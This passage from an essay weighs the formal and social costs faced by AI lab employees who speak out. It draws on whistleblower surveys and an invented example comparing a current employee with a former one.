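*Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (A. J. Brown and colleagues, 2008) reports a much lower figure from a survey of whole workplaces, answered by 7,663 employees of 118 public agencies. About 22% of those who had reported wrongdoing said that managers or colleagues had treated them badly because of it, and they blamed managers more often than colleagues. Public servants have more job security than engineers at a private lab, many of the reports presumably concerned small matters, and the survey would have missed people who had already left because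 of mistreatment. But the gap between 22% and 69% is too large to treat the higher figure as an ordinary employee's chance of being shunned.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought about 17% of them to light. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee said the company had fired them, pushed them into resigning or significantly changed their duties. Many also described moving to another industry, and often to another town, to escape harassment.

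The 82% comes from a small group, because 17% of 216 is only about 37 people, even if every employee in the sample had given a name. The economists also studied only large frauds that became public. A company has more reason to punish an employee who exposes a ruinous fraud than one who asks an awkward question in a meeting, and the sample would leave out any employee whom managers silenced early.

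The same study suggests that a large enough reward leads some people to accept both informal sanctions and the risk to their jobs. American law allows people who expose fraud against the government to keep part of what it recovers. Such cases are common in health care, because the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those elsewhere, though the rewards are not the only difference between health care and other industries. Someone who warns that a future AI model may be dangerous can't expect a similar reward, because there is no stolen money to recover.

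Most of these whistleblowers reported fraud or other misconduct, while many AI critics object to legal conduct and so have less protection from dismissal. Their colleagues may also find it easier to think they are wrong, because there is no invoice or forged signature to settle the matter.

### An invented example with two employees

In an invented example, Ines works at a lab that Owen left last year, and both want to publish the same criticism. Ines earns a $350,000 salary and has $2.4 million in shares that vest evenly over the next three years. If the lab dismissed her, she would spend six months looking for work and then earn $450,000 a year elsewhere. Over three years she would receive $3.45 million if she stayed and $1.125 million if she were dismissed, so losing her job would cost her about $2.3 million.

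Owen has $2.4 million in vested shares and never signed a gag clause. The lab can't dismiss him, but there is a small chance it will accuse him of revealing secrets, which would cost him $300,000 in legal fees. Suppose each has a 30% chance of losing several friends and the trust of many peers, and each would pay $200,000 to avoid it.

| | Ines, current employee | Owen, former employee |
|---|---|---|
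| Chance of a formal penalty | 10% | 1% |
| Cost of that penalty | $2,325,000 | $300,000 |
| Average formal cost | $232,500 | $3,000 |
| Average informal cost | $60,000 | $60,000 |

The formal cost is almost four times the informal one for Ines, while for Owen the informal cost is 20 times the formal one. Social costs dominate for Owen because the lab has little left to take from him, not because he faces a harsher social penalty than Ines. His total is about $63,000 and hers is about $292,500, so a former employee who worries mainly about losing friends may still be in a much safer position than a current one who worries mainly about losing shares.

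The answer for Ines depends heavily on her chance of dismissal. If it were below about 2.6%, the informal cost would be larger even for her. Hubinger and the others who agreed with Coxon may have faced a chance that low after Dario Amodei had said much the same. The informal cost would also be larger if Ines would pay more than about $775,000 to keep her friends and reputation. Some people would pay that much, and others would find the question absurd, which is a weakness of any calculation that puts a dollar value on friendship.

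If Owen had signed a gag clause that put his shares at stake, and the lab had a 50% chance of enforcing it, his average formal cost would rise to $1.2 million. That is closer to what Kokotajlo thought he stood to lose, though Kokotajlo's risk came from refusing to sign.

Averages also don't show how bad the worst outcome would be. Owen has $2.4 million in shares and can probably afford a bad year if he can sell them. A recent hire with student debt and a visa that depends on the job may not be able to accept even a 1% chance of dismissal.

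### How one kind of cost can lead to the other

The example treats the two costs as separate, but losing standing can make a dismissal more expensive. Suppose Ines applies for one job every two weeks and one in 13 applications normally succeeds, so her search takes six months on average. If former colleagues tell employers that she is difficult and her chances halve, the average search takes a year. The extra six months cost her $225,000. The table leaves this out because she loses that income only if she loses both her job and her standing.

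A dismissal can also damage the critic's reputation, because the reason an employer gives influences what future employers and peers think. Other labs may hesitate to share secrets with someone OpenAI accused of leaking, even if the leak was trivial. The executive who lost her job in January 2026 has to answer an accusation of discrimination as well as find work. A court might eventually award her money, but some people who read the accusation may never read the judgment.

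Aschenbrenner recovered quickly. He published a widely read series of essays on the future of AI within two months of his dismissal, and by 2025 his investment firm managed more than $1.5 billion. Investors evidently trusted his judgement despite OpenAI's reason for dismissing him. Few dismissed employees have his contacts or his talent for publicity, so his recovery is weak evidence of how an ordinary engineer would fare.

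A critic can also lose standing by protecting their money. In the thread about Kokotajlo, one commenter argued that signing a non-disparagement agreement with a major AI company should probably rule a person out of leadership jobs in AI safety. Another defended ordinary confidentiality agreements, having signed several with OpenAI, including one to attend an event. But they thought people with secret non-disparagement agreements should probably not hold jobs in which others might take their silence about a company as approval. To remain eligible for these jobs by both commenters' standards, an employee would have had to risk losing their shares.

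Colleagues who own equity have a financial reason to resent a critic. If an accusation lowered a lab's value by 1%, a colleague with $3 million in shares would lose $30,000 on paper. That colleague may sincerely believe the accusation was unfair without knowing how much the loss contributed to that belief. Such resentment could become more common once a lab's shares trade publicly, because employees could watch the price on the day a critic speaks.
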